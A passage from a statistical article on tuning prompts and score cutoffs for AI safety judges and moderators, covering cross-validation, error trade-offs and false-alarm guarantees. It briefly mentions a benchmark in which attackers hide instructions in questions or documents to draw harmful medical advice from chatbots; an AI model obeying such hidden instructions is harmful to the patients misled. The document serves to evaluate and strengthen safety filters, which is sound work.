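With pooled means, Spec can take only 11 values, and several prompts may tie at 1 in the same selection part. The winner then depends on how the software breaks ties. Many programs take the first tied option, which would favour the basic prompt if it came first in the list, as it does in the paper. This rule would also produce unanimous picks without any evidence that the prompt is better.

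Ties can't explain all the results for Spec, since the rubric prompt is fourth in the list and won as often as basic did. The value of 0.941 also suggests that Ivry and Watanabe averaged Spec over many subsets, which would make ties rare. Still, anyone repeating the procedure should decide on a tie-break in advance, such as choosing the tied prompt with the higher Sens.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

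Ivry and Watanabe calculated their intervals with a bootstrap that resamples conversations. In each round they drew 100 source conversations at random with replacement, so some were drawn several times and about 37 were not drawn at all. They kept all the variants of each conversation drawn and recalculated the measures. They ran 1,000 rounds and took the middle 95% of each measure's results as its interval. Drawing single variants would have treated near-duplicates as independent and made the intervals too narrow.

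They don't say whether they chose the prompt again in each round. If they didn't, the intervals measure how much a given prompt's result varies and leave out the chance that a different sample of conversations would have led to a different prompt. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a section of an online textbook, makes the same point about choosing a model's input variables, which is that resampling can't measure the effect of a choice made outside it.

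For LLaMA's Sens on exact transcripts, this probably makes little difference, because the basic prompt was best in all five selection parts. It could matter for the Audio Flamingo configuration with the 3–2 split. When the selection is repeated, both copies of a conversation drawn twice must stay in the same fold, or the leakage returns.

Even a bootstrap that repeats the selection would miss some variation, because the intervals are computed with the wording of the five prompts and the variants from GPT-4o held fixed. Zhang's experiments with reworded prompts suggest that wording alone could move the results by more than the width of these intervals.

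### Choosing a numerical cutoff

Suppose a platform has 500 labelled conversations, 100 unsafe and 400 safe, and its judge flags every conversation with a safety score at or below a cutoff. The platform wants to catch as many unsafe conversations as possible while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. It splits the conversations into five folds, each with 20 unsafe and 80 safe, keeping conversations from the same source in the same fold.

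The table compares four candidate cutoffs. The first number in each cell is how many unsafe conversations the judge catches, and the second is how many false alarms it raises.

| Fold | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 / 2 | 17 / 3 | 18 / 4 | 19 / 7 |
| 2 | 16 / 3 | 17 / 4 | 18 / 5 | 18 / 8 |
| 3 | 15 / 2 | 16 / 2 | 17 / 3 | 18 / 6 |
| 4 | 14 / 5 | 16 / 7 | 17 / 10 | 18 / 14 |
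| 5 | 16 / 3 | 17 / 4 | 18 / 4 | 19 / 7 |
| All | 76 / 15 | 83 / 20 | 88 / 26 | 92 / 42 |

Each selection part has 320 safe conversations, so the 5% limit allows up to 16 false alarms. A higher cutoff catches at least as much harm as a lower one, so the platform picks the highest cutoff that stays within the limit.

| Held-out fold | False alarms in the selection part at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 | Cutoff picked | Held-out unsafe caught | Held-out false alarms |
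|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 17, 22 | 0.45 | 15 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
| 2 | 12, 16, 21 | 0.50 | 17 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| 3 | 13, 18, 23 | 0.45 | 15 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
| 4 | 10, 13, 16 | 0.55 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| 5 | 12, 16, 22 | 0.50 | 17 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Over the five held-out folds, the judge flags 81 of the 100 unsafe conversations and 22 of the 400 safe ones. The true-positive rate is 81% and the false-alarm rate is 5.5%, which is slightly over the limit even though the chosen thresholds met it on every selection part. Most of the excess comes from fold 4, which has the most false alarms. When fold 4 is held out, a threshold of 0.55 meets the limit on the other four folds, so the platform chooses 0.55 and then tests it on the fold where it does worst.

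The platform can get a final cutoff in two common ways. It can apply its rule once to all 500 conversations, which allows 20 false alarms and gives 0.50, or it can take the median of the five picks, which is also 0.50. When the two differ, using all the data keeps the rule that the platform tested, while the median depends less on one unusual fold.

At a cutoff of 0.50, the true-positive rate on the full data set is 83% and the false-alarm rate is 5.0%. The platform should report the held-out rates instead, because these better-looking figures come from the same conversations it used to choose the cutoff. The spread of the chosen cutoffs is also worth reporting, because a slightly different sample could have led to a noticeably different filter. On the full data, the false-alarm rate rises from 3.8% at a cutoff of 0.45 to 6.5% at 0.55.

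scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* function automates much of this. By default, it tries 100 thresholds with five-fold cross-validation, picks the best one, and retrains the classifier on all the training data. Its documentation gives an example with 1,000 artificial items, a quarter of them set aside for testing before tuning. Tuning lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.342. On the test set, the classifier then found 17 of the 26 items in the rarer class instead of 12, but raised 11 false alarms instead of 3. The function also returns the best score it found while tuning, which has the same flaw as the 83% above.

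A ready-made safety judge needs no retraining, so scikit-learn's "prefit" option can tune its threshold directly on whatever data the user supplies. The main warning in the library's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* is never to train a classifier and tune its threshold on the same data. A fine-tuned judge may separate safe from unsafe conversations almost perfectly in its training data, and a cutoff that works there can be badly wrong for new conversations.

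### What the held-out average estimates

The rates of 81% and 5.5% come from two folds with a cutoff of 0.45, two at 0.50 and one at 0.55. They therefore estimate how well the platform's rule for choosing a cutoff works with about 400 conversations, rather than how well any single cutoff works. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* likewise explains that, for medical tests, the cross-validated error describes the method for building a model, and that the model to use afterwards is the one built from all the samples.

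Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in ordinary linear regression the cross-validated error is a better estimate of the average error over many possible training sets than of the error of the particular model fitted.

The platform needs new labelled conversations to measure the error rates of the 0.50 cutoff itself, because it used the existing 500 to choose that cutoff. If a cutoff was fixed in advance, such as a vendor's default, the platform can measure its error rates directly on all 500.

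Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow, because cross-validation uses each item both to fit models and to test them, which makes the results of different folds correlated. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The problem should be smaller for a safety judge, because a choice among four cutoffs is far more stable than a model with 1,000 inputs, but treating five folds as five independent experiments is still a mistake.

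### Tuning the prompt and the cutoff together

With five prompts and four cutoffs, a platform has 20 combinations to choose from. The simplest approach is to pick the combination that does best in the selection part and test it on the held-out fold. This works as long as the held-out fold has no influence on the choice of prompt or cutoff. Picking the prompt on all the data and then cross-validating only the cutoff breaks that rule, because the held-out conversations have already influenced the choice of prompt.

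The simple approach has a weakness of its own. It compares each prompt at the cutoff that suited it best on those same conversations, which favours prompts with lucky cutoffs. Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second set of folds inside each selection part:

1. Set aside one outer fold, and split the remaining sources into four inner folds.
2. For each prompt, choose a cutoff on three inner folds and measure the result on the fourth. Do this for each inner fold in turn.
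3. Pick the prompt with the best average result, and choose its cutoff again on the whole selection part.
4. Test this prompt and cutoff on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the other outer folds.

For a fixed judge, this takes no extra scoring. If the platform also fine-tunes the judge, the inner folds matter much more, because the judge's scores on its own training data are a poor guide to which setting is best.

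Many researchers skip the outer folds and report the winning setting's cross-validated result as its performance. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* criticises this practice. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) tested it on random data with no real difference between the two classes, so any apparent success was luck. The winning setting's error estimate was too optimistic, and the paper recommended nested cross-validation as an almost unbiased alternative.

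How much this matters depends on how many settings there are and how noisy the comparison is. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in the selection measure is at least as important as low bias, because a search can overfit a noisy measure. That counts against selecting by Sens on small samples. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models used in chemistry, notes that the bias may be negligible when only a few stable models are being compared. scikit-learn's *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation* tunes a flower classifier over six settings, and the non-nested score was on average 0.0076 higher than the nested one.

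In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation with 12 algorithms on 115 data sets. They found that ordinary cross-validation generally picked an equally good algorithm, provided there were few settings to tune. They accept that its performance estimate is biased. A platform that only needs to choose a good prompt and cutoff can therefore usually use ordinary cross-validation, but it still needs data from outside the selection to report error rates.

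### A single split instead of five folds

A simpler alternative is to split the data once, choose on one half and check on the other. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) used this method to choose a judge for a medical safety benchmark. The benchmark tests whether chatbots give harmful medical advice when an attacker hides instructions in a question or document. The paper split 300 items with labels validated by human experts into two halves, compared three candidate judges on the first 150, and checked the results on the other 150.

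| Judge | Valid output, first half | Severe cases caught, first half | Severe cases caught, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 91.3% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Lee and colleagues required valid output for more than 99% of items, which ruled out Mixtral, and they chose Qwen.

The large changes between the halves probably reflect the small number of severe cases. All six proportions are consistent with 12 severe cases in the first half and 11 in the second. If those are the actual numbers, Qwen's rise from 0.75 to 0.91 means it missed three severe cases in the first half and one in the second. Over both halves, Qwen and Mixtral would each have caught 19 of 23, so choosing Qwen over Mixtral would have to be justified by other criteria, such as valid output.

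The second half wasn't a completely independent check either, because Lee and colleagues made stability between the halves one of their criteria for choosing the judge. The split also didn't predict how the judge would behave in the main evaluation, where only 72.8% of its 8,515 judgments of attacks had valid output, compared with 100% in the first half.

Five-fold cross-validation would have tested on every labelled item and depended less on one random division. But a single split can measure the error rates of the exact prompt and cutoff that a platform will use, which cross-validation can't. A platform can get both advantages by first setting aside a test set, keeping items from the same source together, and then cross-validating on the rest. The test set needs enough severe cases, because with only 11, one more miss lowers the true-positive rate by nine percentage points.

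## What should a numerical cutoff be chosen to achieve?

In the cutoff example, the platform wanted to catch as much harm as possible while flagging at most 5% of safe conversations. A different objective might have produced a very different filter from the same folds.

### One judge, five cutoffs

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 conversations, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and flags those with a safety score at or below the cutoff. The last four columns show four common objectives, with the best value of each in bold. The cost column assumes that missing an unsafe conversation is as bad as raising 20 false alarms.

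| Cutoff | Unsafe caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | Distance to perfect corner | F1 | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 9 | 1% | 0.44 | 0.550 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 27 | 3% | 0.65 | 0.321 | **0.70** | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 72 | 8% | **0.72** | 0.215 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 135 | 15% | 0.71 | **0.205** | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 270 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.304 | 0.41 | **0.37** |

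Each objective gives a different cutoff. A fifth objective, catching as many unsafe conversations as possible while flagging at most 1% of safe ones, gives 0.2. So the same judge could catch 45 or 95 unsafe conversations, depending only on what the platform optimises.

### Youden's J and the nearest corner

*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes Youden's J as one of the oldest and most widely used criteria for medical tests. It is

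$$J = \text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} - 1$$

This equals the true-positive rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal for random guessing.

The alternative is to pick the point on the ROC curve nearest the top left corner, where a perfect judge would be. That means minimising

$$d = \sqrt{(1 - \text{true-positive rate})^2 + (1 - \text{true-negative rate})^2}$$

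*Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of cutoffs for mental-health questionnaires, notes that both methods give the two rates equal weight. They can still disagree, because the distance method squares the error rates, which penalises one large rate more than two medium ones. In the example, a cutoff of 0.4 misses 20% of unsafe conversations and flags 8% of safe ones, while 0.5 has error rates of 14% and 15%. Maximising J selects 0.4, where the total is smaller, while minimising the distance selects 0.5, where the rates are more even. It's hard to see why a platform would care about the squares of its error rates, so J is easier to justify.

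J gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, so the relative weight of a single miss and a single false alarm depends on how common unsafe conversations are. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe, one percentage point of the miss rate is one conversation and one point of the false-alarm rate is nine. One miss therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. If only 1% of conversations were unsafe, one miss would count as much as 99. A platform that maximises J accepts this weighting, usually without having thought about it.

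One practical advantage of J is that adding more safe conversations of the same kind to the test set doesn't change which cutoff maximizes it.

### F1 and the share of unsafe items

The cutoff that maximizes F1 depends on how common unsafe conversations are. In the example, it is 0.3. If half of the conversations were unsafe, as in many test sets, and the error rates stayed the same, it would rise to 0.5. If only 1% were unsafe, it would fall to 0.2. A cutoff tuned for F1 on a balanced test set can therefore be much too loose for ordinary traffic.

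Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where the best cutoff lies. If *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The denominator of F1 equals the number of unsafe items plus the number of flagged items, so flagging one more item adds 1 to it. If that item is unsafe with probability *s*, flagging it adds 2*s* to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if 2*s* exceeds the current F1. For a judge with calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff is half of the best achievable F1, and since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff is never above 0.5.

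Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.4 flags 57 more conversations, of which 12, or 21%, are unsafe. Because this is less than 35%, which is half of the F1 at 0.3, flagging them would lower F1.

Whether an item gets flagged therefore depends on the other items in the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% probability is worth flagging if every other item has a lower probability. But in a large batch where the others are all at 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3, and an item needs a probability above 1/3 to be worth flagging.

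Another consequence is that a judge with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything. In Ding and colleagues' tests, half of the items are unsafe under the strict policy, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.67. After tuning for F1, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 on both prompts and responses, and WildGuard scored 66.67 on responses. Tuning most likely chose cutoffs that flagged every item, which would make these filters useless despite their respectable F1.

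The rule also helps explain why *SEA-SafeguardBench* found the best F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B at a cutoff of about 0.1. If the probabilities were calibrated, a best cutoff of 0.1 would imply a best F1 of only 0.2. But about half the items in the benchmark's two larger parts are unsafe, so flagging everything in them would already give an F1 of about 0.67, and a calibrated judge's best cutoff would be at least 0.33. The two judges must therefore be giving many unsafe items probabilities that are too low. A lower cutoff compensates for this, but 0.1 is specific to those judges and that test set. The cutoff made little difference for Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model used as a judge, which flagged too much throughout.

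### Putting a price on each error

A platform that can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can minimise the expected cost directly. If *p* is the share of conversations that are unsafe and a miss costs *w* times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per conversation is

$$\text{cost} = (1 - p) \times \text{false-alarm rate} + p \times w \times \text{miss rate}$$

The miss rate is 1 minus the true-positive rate. In the example, the expected loss at a cutoff of 0.6 is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.37. If the share of unsafe conversations fell from 10% to 1%, the cutoff with the lowest expected loss would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, because there would be more safe conversations to flag by mistake and far fewer unsafe ones to miss.

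*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used this formula to compare whole moderators. The benchmark combines seven existing safety tests, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The model with the lowest cost changed with both the prevalence of harm and the cost ratio. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most cases, OLMo-2-7B when harm was rare, and Gemma-2-9B only when harm was common and misses were weighted heavily.

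Hu's average error rates give the costs below. The last two rows are for a platform that uses no model at all.

| Moderator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | *p* = 50%, *w* = 1 | *p* = 5%, *w* = 1 | *p* = 5%, *w* = 10 | *p* = 50%, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
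| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last two rows change the conclusion. When 5% of content is harmful and both errors are weighted equally, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the three models, but flagging nothing has less than half as much. OLMo is never the best option at any prevalence or weighting, because either Qwen or flagging nothing always has a lower weighted error. Gemma is best only in a narrow range, between the cases where Qwen is best and those where flagging everything is. If flagging nothing comes out best and that seems absurd, the platform has probably set *w* too low.

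Hu also compared the models only at the default cutoff of 0.5. Tuning each model's cutoff to the prevalence and cost ratio would lower its cost and might change which models perform best.

With calibrated probabilities, the cheapest cutoff needs no search. Flagging an item with a probability *s* of being unsafe costs 1 − *s* on average, and leaving it costs *w* × *s*, so flagging is cheaper whenever

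$$s > \frac{1}{1 + w}$$

When both errors cost the same, the cutoff is 0.5. When a miss costs 20 times as much, it is 0.048.

Most judges' probabilities are too extreme for this rule. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the two logits by a constant, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The labels and the ranking of the items stayed the same, because dividing the differences by a positive number can't move a probability across 0.5 or change the order of the items.

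Temperature scaling can change labels at any cutoff other than 0.5. A temperature of 2.7 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.75, so a platform with a cutoff of 0.9 would stop flagging that item. Anyone who rescales the probabilities has to set the cutoff again.

The probabilities also need to be calibrated for the platform's own traffic. If they are calibrated on a test set where half the conversations are unsafe, they will be too high for a service where only 1% are. The odds that a conversation is unsafe are 99 times lower on that service, so a conversation with a probability of 50% on the test set should have a probability of about 1% there.

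### Where does harm begin?

With a single *w*, missing a mild insult counts as much as missing bomb instructions. A platform could weight misses differently at each severity level, but it would still have to decide which levels count as unsafe. Changing that decision changes the error rates even if every score stays the same. If mild harm becomes acceptable, flags on mild items change from true positives to false positives.

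FlexBench, Ding and colleagues' test set of 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, makes this choice explicit by defining three policies over five severity tiers. The strict policy allows only the benign tier, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows the moderate tier as well.

On FlexGuard's 0-to-100 risk scale, a higher cutoff is more lenient. Ding and colleagues set the cutoff in two ways. The first needs no labelled data. They follow the scoring rubric, which gives each tier a range of 20 points, so the cutoffs are 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. In the second, they try cutoffs from 0 to 100 on a validation set labelled under the chosen policy and keep the one with the highest F1.

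| Policy | Prompts, rubric cutoff | Prompts, tuned cutoff | Responses, rubric cutoff | Responses, tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80.63 | 83.99 | 75.81 | 75.81 |
| Moderate | 83.60 | 83.08 | 83.22 | 82.68 |
| Loose | 76.63 | 78.26 | 77.03 | 82.38 |
| Average F1 | 80.29 | 81.78 | 78.69 | 80.29 |

Tuning raised the average by about 1.5 points but lowered F1 slightly under the moderate policy. All of the gain on responses came from the loose policy.

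The way Ding and colleagues prepared the training scores may explain this pattern. After a language model scored each item using the rubric, they rescaled the scores to match the item's existing safe or unsafe label, putting safe items between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100. A raw score *r* became 0.4*r* for a safe item and 40 + 0.6*r* for an unsafe one. Moderate harm has raw scores from 40 to 60, but rescaling moves unsafe items in that tier to between 64 and 76. If FlexGuard learned these scores accurately, a loose cutoff of 60 would flag many items that the loose policy allows, and tuning could fix that by raising the cutoff. The moderate cutoff of 40 is where the two ranges meet, so tuning had little to improve.

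Rubric cutoffs also require the scores to follow severity as people see it. Ding and colleagues took 1,000 items that people had sorted into the five tiers and compared those tiers with scores from the language model that labelled FlexGuard's training data. The rank correlation was 0.73 for prompts and 0.72 for responses by Kendall's tau, and 0.83 and 0.81 by Spearman's measure. These results support the order of severity in the training data, but they don't show how well FlexGuard learned it.

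People sometimes disagree about whether content is safe or harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* labels an item "sensitive" when its annotators reached no clear majority, as with some criticism of Thailand's royal family. It counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful, because a chatbot can answer a sensitive prompt carefully. A platform could adopt the same policy by using a stricter cutoff for responses, but only if sensitive items got scores in the middle of the range. *SEA-SafeguardBench* examined three judges, and they mostly scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

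### A limit on false alarms

Many platforms find it easier to name a tolerable false-alarm rate than to say how bad a miss is. They can choose the cutoff that catches the most harm within that limit. This treats any false-alarm rate up to the limit as acceptable and any rate above it as unacceptable, which is crude but easy to check.

The limit on the false-alarm rate should reflect how many cases people can review. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team's analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5% they receive about 750.

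A limit can be combined with another objective. *Gate AI* (2026) chooses the cutoffs with the highest F1 among those with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, which it gives as roughly the rate at which users start to ignore or bypass the detector. This method usually chooses the same cutoff as maximising detection when the limit is tight, but can choose one that flags fewer cases when the limit is looser. With a limit of 10% in the example, maximising detection gives a cutoff of 0.4, while maximising F1 still gives 0.3.

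The limit can also apply to misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two cutoffs for each of its classifiers, one that maximises Youden's J and a "pessimistic" one equal to the lowest risk score of any known harmful item. The pessimistic cutoff misses no harmful item in the data used to set it, but one mislabelled or unusual item can push it so low that the classifier flags most safe content.

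Comparisons between safety methods are fairer when each method has the same limit on refusals of safe prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a single filter on users' prompts with a policy that also reviewed some of the chatbot's answers. Under the same limit, the policy at its original setting was no better than the single filter. Tuning the policy's three cutoffs together then reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 27 out of 720, while refusals of safe prompts stayed at 10 out of 250.

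However, the refusal rate on held-out prompts was over the limit, as it was in the five-fold example. This is common. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) found that cutoffs chosen to meet a limit on measured risk exceeded it on new data in 51.7% of settings, by 1.17 percentage points on average. We would expect a rate close to half, because the best cutoff within a limit usually has a measured rate very close to that limit, and its true rate is about as likely to be above the measured rate as below it.

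### Guaranteeing the limit

To be confident of staying within a limit, a platform has to leave a margin. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a guarantee that requires only safe items. The platform collects *m* safe items that it hasn't used to train the judge or choose its settings, and sets the cutoff so that the judge flags at most a share *q* of them. Then, with probability at least 1 − *d*,

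$$\text{true false-alarm rate} \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2m}}$$

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − *d*, the share of the *m* items below a score differs from the share of all safe items below that score by no more than the square-root term, at every score simultaneously. The bound therefore holds for any cutoff, including the one the platform chose using the same items.

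With 1,000 safe items and *d* = 0.05, the margin is the square root of 3.69 / 2,000, or 4.3 percentage points. A platform that aims for 1% can be 95% sure only that the true rate is at most 5.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and reducing it to half a percentage point takes about 74,000.

The bound is this loose because it covers every cutoff, including those that flag half of the safe items, where sampling error is much larger. The binomial distribution gives a tighter bound for low rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.7%, a sample of 1,000 safe items would contain ten or fewer false alarms only about 5% of the time. So a cutoff that flags ten of the 1,000 has a true rate of at most about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. For the same confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the platform can allow only four false alarms in the sample, because a true rate of 1% would give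 four or fewer about 3% of the time.

A weaker kind of guarantee allows a looser cutoff. Bista and colleagues use conformal prediction, which compares each new item with the safe calibration items. If *k* of the *m* safe items look at least as risky as the new one, its p-value is

$$\frac{1 + k}{m + 1}$$

and the system flags it if the p-value is at most the target rate. For a target of 1% and 1,000 safe items, *k* can be at most nine.

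| Method, with 1,000 safe items and a 1% target | False alarms allowed among the 1,000 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality for all cutoffs | 10 | true rate at most 5.3%, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal prediction | 9 | true rate at most 1% on average over possible calibration sets |
| Binomial calculation | 4 | true rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence |

The conformal guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. A little under half of them would give a true rate above 1%, and about one in 20 would give a rate above 1.6%. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious cutoff and usually more data, so *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends it when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration items.

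Bista and colleagues tested conformal cutoffs on phishing emails, using three models' scores, 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target of 1%. They compared these with ordinary cutoffs chosen on a validation set.

| Source of the scores | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary cutoff | False alarms, conformal cutoff | Phishing and spam caught, ordinary cutoff | Phishing and spam caught, conformal cutoff |
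|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal cutoffs all met the target, but they lowered sensitivity very little for BERT and a great deal for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave so many emails the same score that the next looser cutoff would have exceeded the false-alarm limit. Scoring each email three times with some randomness and averaging the results raised the number of distinct scores to 105. The conformal cutoff then had a sensitivity of 73.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

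Claude's 4.0% is too far from the target to be sampling error, because with 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, the standard error at a rate of 1% is only about 0.24 percentage points. Tied scores are a more likely cause, and an ordinary cutoff that handled ties more carefully might have done nearly as well as the conformal one.

Sometimes no cutoff can meet the guarantee. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* also tried Learn-then-Test, which accepts a cutoff only after a statistical test shows that it meets the limit. The method found an acceptable cutoff in only 21.3% of cases with a risk limit of 5%, and in 76.6% even with a limit of 50%.

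These guarantees don't limit how much harm the judge misses, and they hold only if new safe items resemble the calibration items and the calibration items are independent of one another. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a platform needs at least 299 independent safe items, so Ivry and Watanabe's 100 safe conversations would be too few. With exactly 299 items, the cutoff can't flag any of them.

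## Does the chosen setting hold up on new data?

A cutoff or prompt can do worse on new data if the platform chose it from too few conversations, because part of its apparent success was luck. It can also do worse if the new conversations, the judge or the judge's instructions differ from those in the original test.

### Cutoffs chosen from small samples

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, measured the bias in sensitivity and specificity when they are calculated on the same data used to choose the cutoff. They simulated medical studies with different sample sizes, score distributions and shares of ill patients. In each, they picked the cutoff with the highest Youden's J and compared the apparent sensitivity and specificity with the true values. When both true values were 84%, the apparent values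 were about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference.

The bias arises because a ROC curve from a small sample is jagged, and its highest point is usually too high by chance. A bias of six points is smaller than the random error in such a study. If 20 of the 40 people are ill, the standard error of the sensitivity is about eight points. But averaging over many studies reduces the random error without reducing this bias.

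Leeflang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce bias: assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution, smoothing the ROC curve, and leaving out one person at a time. The more robust methods had less bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong. This matters for safety judges, because a normal distribution poorly describes scores that cluster at 0 and 1. They conclude that reliable estimates still need considerable sample sizes.

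The chosen cutoff can also be far from the best one. *cutpointr* (2020), which describes software for choosing cutoffs, reports that studies of the same kind of breast-cancer marker found highly conflicting "optimal" values. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this variation in real patient data. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as the full population, for which the best cutoff was 8. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and used Youden's J to choose a cutoff from each sample.

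| | Samples of 100 | Samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of "optimal" cutoffs | 2 to 21 | 5 to 11 |
| Average overstatement of sensitivity | 6.4 points | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value. The difference probably arose because only 10% of the participants had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten people with it and 90 without it. The bias disappeared when Levis and colleagues used the cutoff of 8 in every sample instead of choosing a new one for each.

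An earlier study of another depression scale, with 13,255 participants, had similar results. The chosen cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Real studies are often small enough for this variation to matter. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression.

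The same bias affects safety judges, because it depends on the number of items, not their subject. It should be small for a test set with thousands of independent items, half of them unsafe. It is likely to be larger for a platform that labels a random sample of its own traffic. If 1% of conversations are unsafe, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten unsafe ones, as few as the depression cases in a sample of 100.

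*A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) found that medical studies often derive and test a cutoff on the same data. It also found that reviewers then rate the risk of bias as low because the paper states a cutoff, without checking when the researchers chose it. Most of the review's safeguards would also suit papers on safety judges. Researchers would state whether they fixed the cutoff in advance and why they chose it, test it on independent data, and report results at other cutoffs.

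### When the transcripts change

Cross-validation can correct for luck in the choice of setting, but every fold comes from the same data set. If all the transcripts in that set are exact, no fold shows how well the judge will do on automatic transcripts.

Ivry and Watanabe tested this by replacing the exact transcripts with the output of two versions of Whisper. Whisper-Large got 1.95% of the words in unsafe turns wrong, and the smaller Whisper-Base got 5.27%. Each cell below gives the results for text-only judges with exact, Whisper-Large and Whisper-Base transcripts, in that order.

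| Judge | Sens | Spec |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.457 / 0.282 / 0.288 | 0.941 / 0.924 / 0.918 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 / 0.015 / −0.009 | 1 / 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.029 / 0.037 / 0.020 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.127 / 0.226 / 0.213 | 0 / 0.9 / 0.8 |

(LLaMA's figures come from the full evaluation and the others from a separate, smaller test, so only comparisons within a row are safe.)

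LLaMA's sensitivity fell by more than a third but its specificity hardly dropped, even with the best prompt for each kind of transcript.

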